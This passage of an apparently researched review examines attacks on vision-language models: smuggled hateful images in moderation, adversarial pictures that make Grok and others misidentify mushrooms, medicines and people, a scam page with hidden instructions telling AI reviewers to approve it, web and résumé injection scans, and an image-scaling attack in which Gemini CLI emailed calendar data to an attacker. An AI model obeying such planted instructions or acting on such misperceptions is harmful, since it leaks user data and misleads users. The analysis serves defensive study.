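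Their own system makes seven versions of each upload, including blurred, high-contrast and outline versions, and compares them with the same versions of known slurs and symbols. It learns which versions to rely on for a given picture. It caught 95.9% of the hateful pictures and passed 90.6% of the harmless digit pictures, for a balanced accuracy of 93.2%. The design suits a platform that keeps a library of banned symbols, but it can't detect new slogans, and it did worse on families of symbols it wasn't trained on. The harmless pictures were all digit scenes, so its false positive rate on ordinary photographs is unknown.

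### Teaching the model to look harder

Li and colleagues tested two other defences on SmuggleBench, and measured false positives on 1,700 harmless pictures from the web. The first was a longer prompt that told the largest Qwen3-VL to reason step by step, inspecting the picture for odd textures, transcribing everything and considering coded meanings before deciding. This cut the attack success rate from 90.4% to 83.2%, but raised the false positive rate from 1.5% to 4.2%.

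The model extracted the text from 32.8% of the pictures, up only slightly from 31.1%. It seems mostly to have become more likely to flag pictures as harmful. For generated scenes whose shapes form the letters, the attack success rate stayed at 99.0%. A prompt that asks for closer attention to the words can't help if the model's encoder has lost them.

The second defence was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a task. Li and colleagues used half of the smuggled and half of the harmless pictures to fine-tune a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and tested it on the rest. The attack success rate fell from 95.0% to 13.5%, but the false positive rate rose from 1.6% to 8.2%.

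They suspect that the model learned to recognise the style of the test pictures. Attack success fell by 81.5 percentage points, but text extraction rose only from 24.8% to 34.9%. After training, the model flagged 86.5% of the smuggled pictures, so it was right without transcribing the message in at least 51.6% of them (86.5 − 34.9). It may have picked up meaning it didn't write down, but the design of the test made style a useful shortcut. The training and test pictures came from the same sources, and the harmless ones were a general selection from the web, with no matching set of harmless landscapes containing words or notes in messy handwriting. A model that flagged anything in these styles would have scored well. On a real platform, it would also flag harmless pictures from artists and people with bad handwriting, and it might miss a disguise it hadn't been trained on.

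Qu and colleagues made this shortcut harder by training a classifier on hateful images and about 1,500 harmless ones that concealed digits, words or objects. Their best version caught 94.7% of the hateful test images, and its overall accuracy of 93.8% implies that it wrongly flagged about 7% of the harmless ones. The collection contained only 62 hateful messages, so the classifier may still have learned those particular messages.

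Peng and colleagues trained a model to read the messages instead of training it on moderation verdicts, which addresses the cause of the reading failures more directly. During training, a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B received the original picture, a shrunken version and the correct text, while the model in training saw only the original and learned to match the copy's word-by-word predictions. The trained model's reading score on the moderation pictures rose from 26.5 to 88.6, although most of the training pictures were synthetic. It lost some general ability, with its score on OCRBench, a standard reading test, falling from 879 to 833. The study did not test whether the improved model then judges the messages correctly, and results on SmuggleBench give reason to doubt that reading them is enough.

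### What the false positives cost

Harmless uploads vastly outnumber smuggled ones, so the rise in false positives after fine-tuning affects far more pictures than the fall in attack success does. Suppose that a platform receives 1,000,000 pictures, that 1,000 of them contain smuggled messages, and that the other 999,000 are harmless. The fine-tuning results then give the following numbers:

| | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Change |
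|---|---|---|---|
| Smuggled pictures missed | 950 | 135 | −815 |
| Harmless pictures flagged | 15,984 | 81,918 | +65,934 |

Each additional harmful picture caught comes with about 81 additional false flags (65,934 / 815). If staff spend ten seconds checking each flag, the additional false flags take about 183 hours. If the platform removes flagged pictures automatically, it removes nearly 66,000 more harmless pictures.

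Fine-tuning makes the flags more useful on average, but it also means five times as many pictures to review. Before fine-tuning, the model raised about 320 false flags for every smuggled picture it caught, and afterwards about 95. The model was so poor at the start that this ratio improved despite a large rise in false flags.

The longer prompt produces more false flags per additional catch than fine-tuning does. It catches 72 more smuggled pictures but adds 26,973 false flags, or about 375 for each additional catch. The two defences were tested on different models, so these results don't show whether prompting or fine-tuning works better in general.

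These numbers depend on every upload going to the model. A cascade like TikTok's would send it only a small share, which would reduce both the false flags and the number of smuggled uploads caught. The numbers also depend on smuggled uploads resembling SmuggleBench, with each kind of disguise equally common, and on harmless uploads resembling the web pictures in the test. The false positive rates come from only 850 harmless test pictures, of which the model flagged about 14 before fine-tuning and 70 after.

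The share of smuggled uploads is invented, and it matters most. If p is that share, c the increase in the catch rate and f the increase in the false positive rate, then

additional false flags per additional catch = (f / c) × (1 − p) / p

For the fine-tuned model, f / c is 0.066 / 0.815, or about 0.081. Each additional catch comes with about 8 false flags if one upload in 100 is smuggled, and about 810 if one in 10,000 is. A platform can estimate p by having people examine a random sample of uploads, including those that its models have passed. If one in 10,000 is smuggled, a sample of 50,000 pictures would contain only about five, so even a rough estimate takes a lot of work.

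## Altered pictures that make a model see something else

An adversarial perturbation can make a model describe, confidently and in detail, something that isn't in the picture. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) tested what an attacker could gain from such errors in commercial models, including Grok, the assistant built into the social network X. The model follows its rules and accurately reports what it perceives, but it has misperceived the picture. The ETH Zurich team calls this "authority laundering", because the attacker's falsehood reaches users as the judgment of a system they trust.

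To find the limits of such attacks, the researchers imagined an attacker who could show people one picture and the model another. Even this attacker couldn't make a model with access to live news announce that a living celebrity had died, because no picture would make that an honest answer. But suppose a post shows people a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire, and someone asks the model only who the person is. If the model sees a celebrity's portrait instead, it will name the celebrity, and readers will connect the name with the headline. When the researchers tried this on X, Grok named the celebrity.

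### Why the changes carry over to closed models

Like Ding and colleagues, the researchers could not inspect the commercial models and calculated their changes on public encoders instead, in this case versions of CLIP. Let E(x) be the features that an encoder extracts from a picture x. The calculation looks for an altered picture x′ that stays within a fixed pixel limit of the original but has nearly the same features as a target t:

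E(x′) ≈ E(t)

The target can be another picture or a phrase.

An attack transfers if it also works on a model that the attacker did not use to create it. Encoders differ in design, but developers train them on similar material, and all of them need features that distinguish a watch from a toy. A change that exploits a quirk of one encoder will probably fail on others, but one that adds faint features of the target is more likely to transfer, because any encoder that can recognise the target may detect them.

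Zhang and colleagues made these features visible by altering random noise to match a sentence about a celebrity smoking. A figure resembling the celebrity appeared, holding a cigarette, along with legible pieces of the words. Failed attacks support the same conclusion. In *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that older methods that rarely worked on commercial models made pixel changes resembling uniform noise. The models often described the resulting pictures as blurry or abstract, so they had detected something unusual but had not identified the target.

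### Why training a model to refuse does not help

The rest of the model, A, turns the picture's features and the user's question q into an answer. If the altered picture has nearly the same features as the target, the answers will usually be similar too:

A(E(x′), q) ≈ A(E(t), q)

Training a model to refuse harmful requests or ignore planted instructions mainly changes A, which doesn't help here because a well-trained A gives the right answer about t. The altered picture contains no instruction to reject, and the question is often harmless. When the ETH Zurich team altered a photograph of a death cap, one of the most poisonous mushrooms, to resemble an edible oyster mushroom, Grok confirmed that it was safe to eat. A more truthful and cautious assistant would say the same if it perceived an oyster mushroom.

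Training can do more to protect a model from pictures meant to make it misbehave than from pictures that make it misidentify something. Misbehaviour involves a harmful request and answer that a defence can detect, but a model that misidentifies a mushroom has nothing harmful to refuse. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. In *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models*, Rando, Korevaar and colleagues (2024) made jailbreak pictures that got Chameleon, a family of open models, to give harmful information for 72.5% of test prompts. Defences trained only on text attacks also worked against these pictures.

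Longer reasoning does not reliably protect models against altered pictures. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered pictures so that models would describe a different scene. The attack succeeded on 64% of pictures when GPT-5.5 answered directly and on 70% when it reasoned at length. Li and colleagues saw a similar pattern in older models. They suggest that the reasoning takes place only in text, after the same vision components have processed the picture.

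### Eight photographs of historical events

The ETH Zurich team altered eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing, the September 11 attacks and the assassination of John F. Kennedy. The target for the alterations was a phrase for false news. They asked each of six models about each picture five times, and a smaller model sorted the answers. An attempt succeeded if the tested model called the event fake.

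| Model | Called the event fake | Attempts out of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview | 100% | 40 |
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 39 |
| GPT 5.4 | 67.5% | 27 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 27 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | 15 |

The test used only eight pictures, so small differences between models mean little. The failures were spread widely, though, and for seven of the eight pictures every model gave the wrong answer at least once, even Claude, which made 15 errors in total. The authors write that every model except Claude failed in most attempts, but Qwen failed in just under half.

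The paper reports no results for the unaltered photographs, so the table can't show how many errors the alterations caused. The models would probably have recognised most of these events in the originals.

It is also unclear what the models saw in the altered pictures. When ChatGPT called the moon landing picture fake, it said the image looked altered or synthetic, which was true. If it noticed the editing and wrongly concluded that the landing never happened, that was an error of judgment more than of perception. Some models may also have read faint text, since altering a picture to match a phrase can leave fragments of its words in the image. A useful control would alter the same photographs by the same amount towards an unrelated subject. If the models still called the events fake, the likely cause would be the traces of editing.

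### Medicines and faces

Tests with a picture as the target fit the team's explanation better. In one, the researchers altered a photograph of Roaccutane, an acne medicine that can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a supplement for pregnant women. GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Llama 4 Maverick each said in all five attempts that the product was safe to take during pregnancy. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the medicine and gave a warning. A related Gemini model had failed every attempt with the historical photographs, so a model that resists one altered picture may not resist another.

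In a larger test, researchers took portraits of ten public figures and altered each one to resemble each of the other nine people. They then asked four models who was in the 90 resulting pictures. (GPT 5.4 and Claude refused to identify people.) The models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases, but named the person the picture was altered to resemble in only 22% to 54%. Hiding what a picture shows is thus easier than making a model see one particular thing instead, and hiding it is often enough to get a banned picture past a filter.

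Checking a picture with another tool may repeat the error. Google's reverse image search, which looks for pictures similar to an upload, returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump. An assistant that had already misidentified the photograph as Musk could treat those results as confirmation.

### Recommending the wrong product

For the shopping tests, the ETH Zurich team first showed the models a simple $50 watch and a $440 Casio G-Shock, and all of them recommended the G-Shock. The researchers then altered the picture of the $50 watch so that the models would mistake it for a $10,000 Rolex, and every model recommended the $50 watch instead. If a dishonest seller uploaded a photograph of a Rolex, shoppers and the marketplace's staff would see the fraud. The altered picture still shows the real product, so the seller can more easily deny having done anything wrong.

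The next test used ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent. The researchers took a screenshot of Amazon's top results for "smart watch" and replaced one product's picture with a picture of a candy watch, altered so that a model would see an Apple Watch. Atlas recommended the candy watch and called it "more premium" than the others. This test is closer to real shopping than a comparison of two photographs on their own, but the agent did not buy anything, and the altered picture never went through Amazon's checks and image processing because the researchers edited a screenshot instead of uploading a listing.

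The same method can damage a competitor. All six models preferred a $400 Apple Watch to a $280 Samsung watch until the team altered the Apple Watch's picture to resemble a toy candy watch to the models. According to the paper's main text, most models then changed their recommendation, but according to a figure caption, all of them did. Half the usual pixel limit was enough. The attack requires control over the picture of the rival's product, which a seller normally doesn't have, but someone who posts a comparison on social media chooses both pictures.

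These experiments show that the attack can reverse a recommendation, but they did not measure how often it would. Each comparison used one set of products, and in the two-watch tests the models had little information besides the pictures. A shopping assistant that also weighs prices, reviews and written specifications might notice that $50 is too low a price for a real Rolex.

### Altered pictures and moderation verdicts

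Two commercial classifiers that had flagged a set of explicit images stopped doing so after Zhang and colleagues altered them.

Nie and colleagues tested vision-language models as moderators, using pictures from UnsafeBench, a public collection of safe and unsafe images. Each model had to decide whether a picture belonged to a particular category of unsafe content. Across four categories, GPT-5.5 detected an average of 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before they were altered and 9.1% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8's average fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models justified their verdicts by describing harmless scenes, such as people walking near a wall when the picture showed violence.

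The study includes results for the unaltered pictures, so it shows much more clearly than the historical test that the alterations caused the errors. It also measures actual verdicts, which no published test of hidden instructions in pictures appears to have done.

However, Nie and colleagues allowed pixels to change twice as far as in most of the ETH Zurich tests. With the smaller limit, their attack's average success in making six commercial models describe the wrong scene fell from 81.4% to 47.7%. The effect on moderation would probably shrink too, though they report no moderation results at that limit. They also tested the models alone, whereas on a platform the picture would first be resized and compressed, and other filters might catch it.

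### What weakens the attack

The ETH Zurich researchers chose the originals and targets by hand, and some pairs work much better than others. They say they included a range of outcomes, not only successes. Even so, their rates describe pictures that people experienced in these attacks considered suitable, so a random upload might be harder to alter convincingly. The researchers nevertheless regard the rates as a minimum, because a determined attacker could test several versions first.

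The alterations also leave visible traces, especially in high-resolution pictures. The team defines an attack as successful only if people still accept the picture as what it originally showed, but the paper reports no test of this with human viewers. Larger changes make the attack stronger but easier to see. In the test with public figures, halving the limit on pixel changes reduced the rate at which models named the chosen person almost to zero.

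Models can sometimes detect the traces too. When the researchers showed several models an original and its altered copy side by side, the models answered that the two pictures showed different people. When asked which picture was altered, they all picked the right one. Because the question revealed that one of the pictures was altered, the result doesn't show how well a model would screen ordinary uploads or how many harmless ones it would flag.

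Prominent text makes the attack much weaker. The medicine packages required four times the usual pixel limit, and the models still often mentioned the original words. With screenshots of news articles, the attack failed on every model when the researchers altered only the photograph. When they altered a whole screenshot, including the text, five of six models named the wrong man as the article's subject, even though the headline gave the correct name. But when a question directed the model to the text by asking what the article said about the person, the model identified the person correctly.

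Long answers can expose the error. In another test, the researchers altered a picture of Tylenol, a common painkiller, so that a model would mistake it for Roaccutane. Grok warned against taking the drug during pregnancy and named Roaccutane as the reason. A user holding a box of Tylenol could notice the mismatch. When asked for a single sentence, Grok gave the same wrong advice without the explanation. Moderation systems that take only a Yes or No from the model, as TikTok's does, also leave out this clue. A platform could keep a description of each picture for staff to check, though the study did not test this as a defence.

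The team reported its findings to xAI, which runs Grok, on 3 February 2026 and offered to delay publication for two months. xAI had not responded when the team published the paper, and no later public reply is known.

### Does misperception transfer better than instructions?

Zhang and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and prompt injections carried by pictures do not transfer consistently between models, but that changes which make a model misrecognise a picture do. The research they cite supports a narrower version of this claim.

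*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) provides the strongest evidence on jailbreaks, with tests on more than 40 open models. The altered pictures always worked on the models used to calculate them but had little or no effect on others, even when the researchers used eight models at once to calculate them. The attacks transferred only between very similar models. In one case, versions of a model trained on additional data gave harmful answers 40% to 60% of the time, compared with about 15% before the attack and 87.5% for the model attacked directly. The researchers explicitly do not claim that transferable attacks are impossible, and they did not test planted instructions.

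Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, offer an explanation. They imagine two networks that always give the same answers but represent their inputs differently inside, as if someone had rotated one network's features. An attack on the input affects both networks equally. An attack calculated on the first network's internal features affects the second only as far as the relevant directions happen to line up. If θ is the angle between them and H is the number of dimensions, the share of the effect that carries over is

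R = cos θ, with an average size of about √(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 dimensions, the average size is about 1.2%, and half the time the effect goes in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues argue that pictures affect a vision-language model much like changes to its internal features do. Each model uses its own component to translate visual features for the language model, and the translations they measured differed widely. A pattern tuned to trigger one language model is therefore meaningless in another.

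Misperception must also pass through the same component, so this theory alone doesn't explain why it transfers better. A plausible reason is that every model must translate the features of a watch into something its language model recognizes as a watch, so a change in the apparent subject can survive that translation even if a finely tuned trigger cannot. Gupta and colleagues did not test this.

The evidence that misperception transfers "consistently" is weaker. The attack by Li and colleagues, which the ETH Zurich team cites for this point, succeeded on 95% of pictures with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and 78% with Gemini 2.0, but only 29% and 37% with two Claude models. Four earlier methods did much worse, and the best reached 42% on GPT-4o. A rough resemblance to the target counted as success. GPT-4o's descriptions contained all the target's keywords for only 13% of the pictures.

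Nie and colleagues later ran the same attack on newer models. It succeeded 29% of the time on GPT 5.4, 43% on Claude 4.6 and 38% on Gemini 3.1. They used a stricter definition of success, so better resistance may explain only part of the drop from 95%. Their own attack, computed using the same public encoders, succeeded 77% to 82% of the time on these three models. Resistance to one method is therefore weak evidence of resistance to another, and Claude's apparent advantage in earlier tests had largely disappeared.

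None of these papers compares misperception and planted instructions on the same models with the same measure of success. The jailbreak studies mostly used open models and required a detailed harmful answer for success, while the misperception studies used commercial models and often counted a loosely similar description as a success. These choices may explain some of the difference in transfer.

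The claim also applies only to instructions encoded in pixel patterns. The pictures that changed the tone of answers without containing any writing are consistent with it, since they had no such effect on GPT-4o. But an instruction written in letters doesn't depend on models sharing internal features, because any model that can read may understand it. Keeping a moderation model's design secret may therefore protect it against instructions encoded in pixels, but much less against misperception and almost not at all against legible text.

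## A scam advertisement with hidden text for an automated reviewer

Researchers made nearly all the attacks described so far. In December 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported one that appears to be the work of a scammer. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents*, published in March 2026, also describes the case.

The scam was a web page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page's author had also put text in its code that was hidden from visitors. In it, the author told any AI system reviewing the page to approve the advertisement and claimed that compliance staff had already checked it. The page contained 24 injection attempts, whereas about three quarters of the pages in Unit 42's data contained only one. The attempts used different methods to deliver much the same message. The author had labelled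 these methods in the code and may have been working through a list, hoping one would get past a filter.

The hidden text was in the web page, not in an uploaded picture. A reviewing system that processes the page's code or extracted text would receive it, but one that receives only a screenshot would probably miss most of it. In one attempt, a script drew the words as pixels when the page loaded, and Unit 42 notes that some tools might recover them with OCR. Even then, the picture would exist only on the scammer's own page, not as an upload to a platform.

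Unit 42 also knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had worked against a deployed advertisement reviewer. It nevertheless calls this case a "bypass" in its heading, which may explain why some retellings claim more. Wondrasek, in *IPI in the Wild*, describes it as the first confirmed case of a manipulated AI reviewer. *Notes from Underground*, by Proofpoint, another security company, says only that the text was intended to deceive such systems.

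The page is good evidence of what its author wanted, but to confirm that the hidden text worked, someone would need to know that an AI reviewer read and approved the page and would have rejected it without that text. Normally, only the advertising platform would have that information.

### How common such text is on the web

In Unit 42's data, 9.5% of attacker aims were to get past AI moderation, 28.6% were to produce irrelevant output, and 14.2% were to destroy data. Unit 42 gives no totals, so these percentages don't show how common any of the attacks are. They may also depend heavily on how Unit 42 counted. If it counted each injection separately, the glasses page alone could account for much of the 9.5%.

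A Google study published on 23 April 2026 covered a much larger part of the web. It used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages, mostly from static English-language sites. Software first searched for phrases typical of prompt injection. Google's Gemini model then classified each suspicious passage by its purpose and by whether it belonged in the surrounding document, and people checked the results.

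The later steps were necessary because most of the initial matches were harmless. Research papers, blog posts and security articles quote injected instructions to explain them, and a phrase search returns these quotations along with real injection attempts.

Most of the real attempts were crude. Some were pranks that told an AI assistant to change its tone, and others asked assistants to recommend a business or to leave the site alone. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and at least one of these was a website author's experiment. Some pages told assistants to delete the user's files, but Google thought these instructions were unlikely to work as written. Google saw little sign that attackers had adopted the more advanced methods researchers published in 2025.

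Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) compares these results with a report that the security company Forcepoint published the same week. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, but Forcepoint found the same injection templates on several sites, which it took as a sign of organised tooling. It also found a page with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money.

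Google's most quoted result is a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google published no counts, so the rise could have been from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Infobae's *Google escaneó la web buscando trampas para los agentes de IA* (2026) points out that three months are too short to establish a trend. If Google counted pages, a single large site adding an instruction to all its pages could have caused much of the rise.

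### Counts from a second scan

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) provides the counts that Google left out, though for a slightly earlier period. The researchers searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 typical phrases. They grouped similar matches together, reviewed the 27,860 results, and confirmed 12,075 injections (43%) on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts (roughly, websites).

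That is about one page in 124,000 and one host in 87,000. The true rates are probably higher, because the search could miss unusual wording and text in languages other than English. The figures can't serve as a baseline for Google's 32%, because the two teams used different phrases and categories.

Site owners planted about 81% of the injections themselves. Another 2,124 were in material that outsiders supplied to a platform, such as job advertisements and marketplace listings, and 220 were in comments and other user posts. These last two groups, together 19% of the total, are the most like the uploads that a moderation model reviews.

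Many of the injections were defensive. The team added injections found through two other search services, bringing the total to 15,387, and sorted them by purpose, counting some more than once. About 4,100 were meant to stop AI systems from reusing a site's content and 3,100 to expose bots. The study counted 1,521 meant to improve the reputation of a business, product or person, and only 13 meant to extract data. It has no category for deceiving an advertisement reviewer.

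Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections. This fits Forcepoint's observation, but site owners copying instructions from blog posts could produce the same pattern without organised attackers. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection at that time.

### Whether the instructions work

The same team tested 100 of the injections on 13 models. They gave each model the page in four formats, asked it for a summary, and checked by hand whether it followed the injected instruction instead.

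| Models | Trials | Followed the instruction | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| Medium open | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% |
| Large open | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% |
| Closed commercial | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% |

The 0.6% for closed models is five of 800 trials. In six trials across the study, a model warned about the injection but followed it anyway.

These rates are far below those in most of the laboratory studies of pictures. Laboratory attackers tailor their wording or pixels to the task, whereas these website authors mostly wrote generic commands without knowing which model would read them. Many of the commands were also not aimed at a system that summarises pages. The low rates therefore apply to the attempts on the web in 2025, and a careful attacker with a particular target could do better.

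Models also followed the instruction more often when they received the page as plain text (3.9% of trials) than when they received its HTML code (1.1%). Some models failed to produce a usable answer when the code was too long for them. Khodayari and colleagues explain that the code, unlike the plain text, contains clues that the instruction is hidden. The same could happen with pictures, though the study did not test this. If a platform's OCR software copies faint writing from the corner of a photograph into the prompt, the model receives the words without their size, colour or position.

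### Hidden text in résumés

Employers also use language models to screen documents from strangers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026). The résumés came from two collections, one covering July 2024 to November 2025 and the other July 2019 to December 2025.

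The detector first applied simple rules to find text that a person could not see on the page. A language model then classified the text as either an attempt to manipulate screening or a formatting accident. The detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%.

Over 90% of the flagged résumés contained only extra skills, experience or phrases from the job advertisement. The researchers count this as a kind of prompt injection. Such text can mislead a screening system, but it contains no instructions. Instructions appeared in 9.5% of the flagged résumés in the newer collection and 4.3% in the older one, or about 140 résumés in total. That is one in 1,400 of all the résumés studied, though reports of this study can give the impression that 1% of applicants hide instructions.

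Hidden keywords also predate language models. Walsh (2026) points out in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* that websites used hidden text to manipulate search engines a quarter of a century ago. Some of the résumés from 2019 also contained hidden text, presumably aimed at older keyword-matching software.

The abstract says that the share of such résumés has risen noticeably over the past one to two years, but the detailed results show that it rose and then fell. In the longer collection, the share was between 0.6% and 0.8% until the end of 2023, about 1.2% in 2024, and 0.67% in the second half of 2025. In the newer collection, it fell from about 1.5% to 1.0%, but the estimated number of manipulated résumés still grew because hireEZ was receiving more résumés overall.

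Zhang and colleagues call their 1% a conservative lower bound, since the detector may miss some hidden text. But it also raises false alarms. They estimate from manual checks that 86% of its flags were correct, which would reduce the 1% to about 0.9%. To look for misses, they inspected 100 résumés that this detector and a second one had both passed, and found no hidden text. If a share p of such résumés contained some, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n would be

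(1 − p)ⁿ

This chance is about 5% when p = 3/n. A clean sample of 100 is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 3% among the résumés that both detectors passed, so the true share could be several times the reported share.

The study doesn't show whether hidden text helped anyone get a job, because the data included no hiring decisions and the researchers chose not to test attacks on working systems. *ResumeShield* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved a candidate's ranking when the candidates were similar and few of them used it, but the advantage collapsed when many did. At a rate of about 1%, hidden text may still help applicants if the system is vulnerable to it.

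### Why pictures are missing from the counts

Both web scans searched text, so they would have missed an instruction that existed only in a picture's pixels. The résumé detector works because PDF files usually store their words separately from the way the page looks, so software can extract the words and check which ones a reader can't see. A photograph stores no separate text to check, and OCR may miss faint writing.

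Common Crawl also leaves out most social media, because it skips sites that require a login or forbid automated copying. Google wrote that injections had been observed on social media and that it was leaving them for a separate study. That study does not appear to have been published by early December 2026.

There is more evidence that criminals are interested in prompt injection than that they use it. Proofpoint found tools for sale in closed criminal forums, from about $150 a month, that generate emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages containing instructions for AI systems. One example puts the instruction in a picture's written description in the page's code, rather than in the picture itself. Proofpoint says most reports of prompt injection still come from research and speculation, and suggests that criminals have little reason to change their methods while deceiving people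 works so well.

None of the attacks that Unit 42, Google and Proofpoint describe used an instruction in an uploaded picture. Since Google's scan could not have detected one, this is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare. People have hidden web addresses and slogans in profile photos to get past moderation, but they intended those messages for human readers.

Platforms are better placed to find out because they have both the pictures and the verdicts. A platform would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen pictures (3 / 0.00001) and find no instructions to be 95% confident that fewer than one upload in 100,000 contains one, a rate close to that for web pages. Its method would also have to read faint text. If the platform did find instructions, it could cover the text, run the same review again several times and see whether the verdict changes.

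## Pictures that change when they are resized

Many systems shrink large pictures before a model processes them, and shrinking can reveal an instruction that was invisible in the original. Attackers usually have to balance hiding text from people against keeping it legible to the model. Shrinking can remove this trade-off, because people see the original picture while the model receives the smaller version, where the text is legible.

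In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits used this method to leak calendar data, in a test described in its *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*. The researchers connected Gemini CLI, a Google program for typing requests to a Gemini model, to Zapier, a service that links apps. This let the model read the user's Google Calendar and send email. The user then uploaded a harmless-looking picture. When the system shrank the picture, an instruction appeared in the smaller copy, and the model followed it by emailing calendar data to the attacker's address. Gemini CLI did not show the user the smaller copy or ask for approval before sending the data.

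Trail of Bits also reports successful attacks on five other products:

- Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers
- Gemini's web interface
- Gemini's programming interface, through a command-line tool called llm
- Google Assistant on an Android phone
- Genspark, an AI product from another company

The company describes a data leak only for Gemini CLI, and it gives no success rates for any of the six products. The tests therefore show that such attacks were possible, but not how reliable they were. Each resizing method requires a different kind of picture, so a picture that works on one product may do nothing on another.

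### Why the smaller copy can look different

Computers store the brightness of a grey pixel as a number, usually from 0 for black to 255 for white. Suppose that a resizer has to turn a row of four pixels into one, and that their values are 200, 200, 200 and 0. A crude resizer that keeps only the last pixel returns 0, which is black. One that averages the row returns

(200 + 200 + 200 + 0) / 4 = 150

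which is a slightly darker grey than most of the row. If the crude resizer treats a whole picture this way, every pixel of the smaller copy comes from a small, regularly spaced part of the original. Those pixels can form an image of their own, while a person looking at the full picture mostly sees the others.

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, used this weakness to make commercial image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun misclassify pictures, without being told how the services resized them. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, credit them with the attack and explain its cause. Let β be the factor by which a resizer reduces each side of a picture, and σ the width, in pixels, of the area it consults for each new pixel. The share r of the original pixels that affect the result is then at most

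r ≤ (σ / β)²

The methods in TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, differed widely when the team examined them. For a picture reduced to a tenth of its width and height, the formula gives these limits:

| Resizing method | Width consulted (σ) | Largest share of pixels used |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour (copies one pixel) | 1 | 1% |
| Bilinear | 2 | 4% |
| Bicubic | 4 | 16% |
| Area (averages everything) | 10 | 100% |

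When resizing uses only a small share of a picture's pixels, an attacker can control the smaller copy by changing few pixels, and the changes are hard to see. Quiring and colleagues showed altered pictures to 36 people and asked what was in them. With the resizing methods from the TensorFlow and OpenCV libraries, people missed the hidden picture in most cases when the pictures were shrunk more than fivefold. The Pillow library uses a wider area of the original as the reduction grows, except in its nearest-neighbour method. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods, participants always noticed the hidden picture.

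### Whether a better resizer solves the problem

These results suggest a simple fix, which is to use a resizer that takes every pixel into account. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) recommends anti-aliasing, which smooths a picture as it shrinks. According to the paper, this reduces performance by only a couple of percent and completely stops the attacks it examined.

Averaging still leaves traces. In the toy row, the black pixel lowers the average from 200 to 150. Quiring and colleagues therefore also designed a filter that replaces each pixel the resizer will use with the median, or middle value, of the pixels around it. The median of 200, 200, 200 and 0 is 200, so the black pixel has no effect. The filter takes more computing time, especially for large reductions.

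Traces too weak to fool a classifier might matter more with a vision-language model. The attack in these tests worked only if the classifier mistook the whole picture for something else, whereas a model that reads text needs only enough contrast to make out the letters. The 2020 experiments did not test written instructions.

Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of resizer, because attacks are not limited to the common methods. In a later experiment that supports this advice, Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026, *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*) generated textured scenes, such as woven fabric and dense foliage, with instructions built into them. These pictures do not need a resizer that skips pixels, because the letters survive averaging, much like the slogans that people can read in a profile photo by squinting. In one test, the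 attack succeeded on 68% of pictures without a defence and 67% with an averaging resizer.

The main test used 300 pictures and four commercial models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. An attempt succeeded if the model did not report the hidden text at 512 by 512 pixels but did report it after the researchers shrank the picture.

| Size after shrinking | Average success |
|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 58.8% |
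| 128 × 128 | 17.7% |
| 224 × 224 | 6.9% |
| 336 × 336 | 5.6% |

The attack therefore works only if the picture is shrunk drastically. Claude models divide a picture into squares, and a picture of 64 by 64 pixels covers only nine of them, so few systems that need to read text would shrink pictures that far. The test also counted an attack as successful if the model merely reported the text when asked what words it could see. When Zhao and colleagues put the pictures on web pages and had two agents use those pages, the agents took actions that served the attacker in about 4% of cases, compared with about 2% in the baseline runs. The team did not test whether people could see the text at full size.

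A moderation system might shrink pictures this far on purpose, because strong reductions can help its model read hidden slogans. They could also reveal a hidden instruction to the model, so a platform that uses this defence should treat any text that appears only in the smaller copy as a warning sign.

### Detecting pictures that change

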